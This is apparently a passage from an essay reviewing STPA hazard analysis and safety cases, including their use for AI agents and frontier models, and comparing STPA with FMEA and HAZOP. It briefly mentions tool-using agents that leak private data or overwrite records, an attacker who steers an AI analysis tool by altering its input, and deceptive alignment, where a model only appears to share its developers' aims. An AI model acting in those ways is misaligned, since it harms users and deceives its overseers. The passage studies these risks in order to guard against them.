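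In *A prospective hazard analysis of real‐time adaptive helical tomotherapy* (January 2026), Hindmarsh, Crowe and colleagues applied STPA to a radiotherapy machine that adapts its treatment in real time. They found risks in the supporting clinical processes as well as in the delivery of treatment. Similarly, the danger in the hospital example came from a nightly job that no doctor saw.

Researchers have also applied STPA to software agents, AI models that can use tools such as databases and code. An agent may leak private data or overwrite an important record while trying to do something useful. In *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, Doshi, Kang and colleagues (2026) propose using STPA to find such hazards in an agent's workflow. They then turn the resulting requirements into formal rules about where data may go and the order in which the agent may use its tools.

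For the hospital assistant, such a rule could bar it from answering a question about allergies until it has queried the live record. Separate software would enforce the rule, so the hospital wouldn't have to rely on the model following an instruction. Doshi and colleagues also want agents to depend less on asking users for confirmation. Waymo's experience in the blackout supports this, because its cars asked for more confirmations than people could give. But a formal guarantee covers only the hazards that somebody has turned into rules. If nobody thought about the age of the index, the agent could obey every rule and still give the doctor an outdated answer.

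*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies the method to an AI tool that performs hazard analyses. The paper's diagram includes the language model, the software that checks the model's output, the step that releases the report and the engineer on call. The hazards include an unlogged call to the model, a report emailed with unresolved errors, and an analysis in which two parts come from different versions of the model without anyone noticing. An attacker could also steer the result by altering the description of the system.

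Most of these are problems of record-keeping, and they matter because engineers will rely on the report later.

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applies System-Theoretic Process Analysis to an AI company's internal deployment of an agent and concludes that the method can identify causes that less structured analyses may miss.

### What a safety case should cover

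A hazard analysis is often used to build a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Britain introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965, and many other industries have since adopted them. Researchers have recently proposed them for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models), and Anthropic and Google DeepMind have included them in their safety frameworks.

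In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) argue that proposals for AI safety cases use the term but leave out much of the method. By their account, these proposals concentrate on what a finished model can do. A developer tests the model for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and argues that it is safe to release because the tests found none. In other industries, engineers begin by defining the system and its context, then identify the hazards, reduce the risks, and keep the argument up to date from the first design until the system is retired.

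Feakins and colleagues compare this with aircraft engineering. Aircraft are safe because of decisions engineers make throughout development, and test flights are only one part of the evidence. For an AI model, the equivalent decisions include what goes into the training data, how the developer trains the model to refuse requests, who may use it and how the company monitors it after release. Each step leaves some risk, and the developer should record who accepted that risk and why.

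Testing is also part of a system's life cycle, as Apollo 1 showed. The July 2026 incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, shows that a test environment can need its own hazard analysis.

The two approaches also differ in which harms they count. In an influential proposal, Clymer and colleagues consider only catastrophes, which they define as billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. Feakins and colleagues apply this definition to a model that pursues the wrong goal. The flaw is the same whether it does a little damage or a lot, so it seems odd to call it a hazard only above a certain level of harm. The hospital assistant could kill a patient but would never reach that threshold.

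Developers have a good reason to start with capabilities. A company that sells a general-purpose model can't list all its uses, but if the model can't help anyone build a weapon, that is true for every user in every setting. This argument works only until a model gains the capability. After that, safety depends on filters, access rules, monitoring and staff, which testing the model alone can't assess. Capability tests also reveal very little about ordinary failures, since a model with no dangerous knowledge could still report an old allergy list.

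It would make sense for the developer to analyse the model and its safeguards, and for the hospital to analyse its own index, update job and staff. The developer would have to give the hospital the information it needs.

Feakins and colleagues read a proposal by Hilton and colleagues as implying that evidence about a company's culture matters only for less capable systems. They suggest instead that a well-run company matters more when a system is more capable and less transparent. That seems right, given how much of the danger at Texas City came from management.

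Some critics reject safety cases for AI altogether. Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argues that they encourage bad reasoning and that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that developers gather evidence for a proper safety case from the start of development. They concede that a bad one becomes "paper safety", a document used to approve a decision already made. That risk is greatest when developers start writing the safety case after finishing the model, because by then they have a strong reason to release it.

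The paper's worked example addresses the hazards of weapons capabilities and of deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' aims. For each, it uses evidence from development, deployment and the period after release, which covers the life cycle well. But the example draws on earlier sketches from the research the paper criticises, so it doesn't show whether starting with the context would have revealed different hazards.

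### Counting what each method finds

Applying STPA and an older method to the same system can show whether STPA finds more. Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017) did this in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, using a car system that warns the driver of a collision and brakes if the driver doesn't react. One researcher did the STPA and another did the FMEA.

| | FMEA | STPA |
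|---|---|---|
| Hazards found | 21 | 22 |
| Also found by the other method | 13 | 13 |
| Found by this method only | 8 | 9 |

Together the two methods found 30 different hazards, so a team that used only one would have missed more than a quarter of them. The two lists differ quite a lot, although their totals are similar and Sulaman and colleagues concluded that the methods give similar results. *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy*, from September 2025, also notes that the two methods concentrate on different aspects of risk and can identify different causes and remedies.

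*A controlled experiment for the empirical evaluation of safety analysis techniques* (2016) compared STPA with FMEA and fault trees on safety-critical software. Participants who used STPA scored 12 percent higher for effectiveness than those who used FMEA, and 21 percent higher than those who used fault trees. They took 22 minutes longer than the FMEA group and 28 minutes longer than the fault-tree group. The methods did not differ significantly in how easy they were to understand or use.

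Leveson argues that many published comparisons are unfair to STPA, because the analysts have little experience with it and the systems are very simple. This is plausible, but Leveson helped to develop STPA and so has an interest in defending it. Leveson considers a 2022 study by Jamal and colleagues the most scientific comparison. It examined a real fertiliser plant, where a section that removes carbon dioxide had both automated and human controls.

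Before the plant opened, an experienced team analysed this section with HAZOP, the guide-word method that BP used at Texas City, and recommended 436 actions. The team missed the need to shut off a seal-gas valve when another piece of equipment tripped, and this contributed to a hydrogen fire. After the fire, a separate team applied STPA to the same section. According to Leveson, its members knew nothing about the incident and could use only information from before the plant opened. They identified the causes and corrections that the plant had discovered after the fire. The STPA team had less than half as many people as the HAZOP team and less than half the time.

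The two studies' findings on speed conflict. Experience may explain the difference, since Leveson says that STPA takes fewer resources than other methods, particularly after training and practice.

### No complete list to score against

A sceptic can object that these counts don't show how good a method is, because nobody has a complete list of a system's hazards. Finding 22 hazards is impressive if the system has 25, but not if it has 200. Counts also depend on how finely the analyst divides hazards. In Sulaman and colleagues' study, for example, two of the STPA hazards each corresponded to two FMEA hazards.

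One reply is to estimate the total from the overlap, as ecologists do when they count fish. They catch some fish, mark them and release them, then see how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. If the two searches are independent, the total is roughly

*N* = *a* × *b* / *m*

where *a* and *b* are the numbers that each search finds and *m* is the number that both find. For the car system, this gives 21 × 22 / 13, or about 36 hazards. The two methods found 30 between them, so about six would remain.

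This estimate is probably too low, because both analysts are likely to find the obvious hazards, which increases the overlap and lowers the estimated total. More importantly, the estimate covers only hazards that at least one of the methods had a chance of finding. If both analysts leave the same cable room or update job outside the boundary, the hazards there don't affect the calculation, so the formula can suggest that a search inside the boundary is incomplete but can't show that the boundary is in the right place.

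Another reply is that a method doesn't need to find every hazard to be worth using. A hospital that finds the problem with its index can fix it without knowing how many other problems exist. This is a good reason to do an analysis, but it doesn't help much in choosing between methods, because it could justify any method that finds something. A third option is to test methods against real accidents, as the fertiliser study did, since each accident provides at least one hazard that certainly belonged on the list.

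### The advantage of hindsight

One objection to testing against accidents is that hazards are easy to find in hindsight. The analyst already knows which valve, cable or truck mattered and can draw the boundary to include it. The hospital example is an extreme case, because its trigger and hazard came before the analysis. Tables for Apollo 13 or Texas City also benefit from hindsight.

Researchers usually deal with this problem by not telling the analysts about the accident, as the fertiliser study tried to do. This removes much of the problem but not all of it, because the STPA team could ask questions about the plant, and the people who answered may have known about the fire. The choice of case also favoured STPA. The researchers picked a plant where HAZOP had already missed something, so on that point STPA could only match or beat HAZOP. A fair test would also include accidents that an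 earlier STPA had missed, to see whether HAZOP would catch them.

A blind test should also count false alarms. A team that lists thousands of scenarios will probably include the one that happened, but the plant's managers couldn't have acted on all of them. Leveson reports the 436 actions from the HAZOP but gives no matching figure for STPA, so it's hard to tell how much the managers would have had to read to find the valve.

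Leveson agrees that the process industry needs more scientific comparisons, including of cost. The cleanest comparison would avoid hindsight by having analysts publish their list before a system goes into use and someone else later compare it with the incidents that occurred. A refinery may run for decades before it explodes, but a hospital assistant that answers thousands of questions a day would produce minor errors within weeks. The sepsis alarm would be a good candidate because Rismani and colleagues listed its unsafe control actions while it was still in shadow mode.
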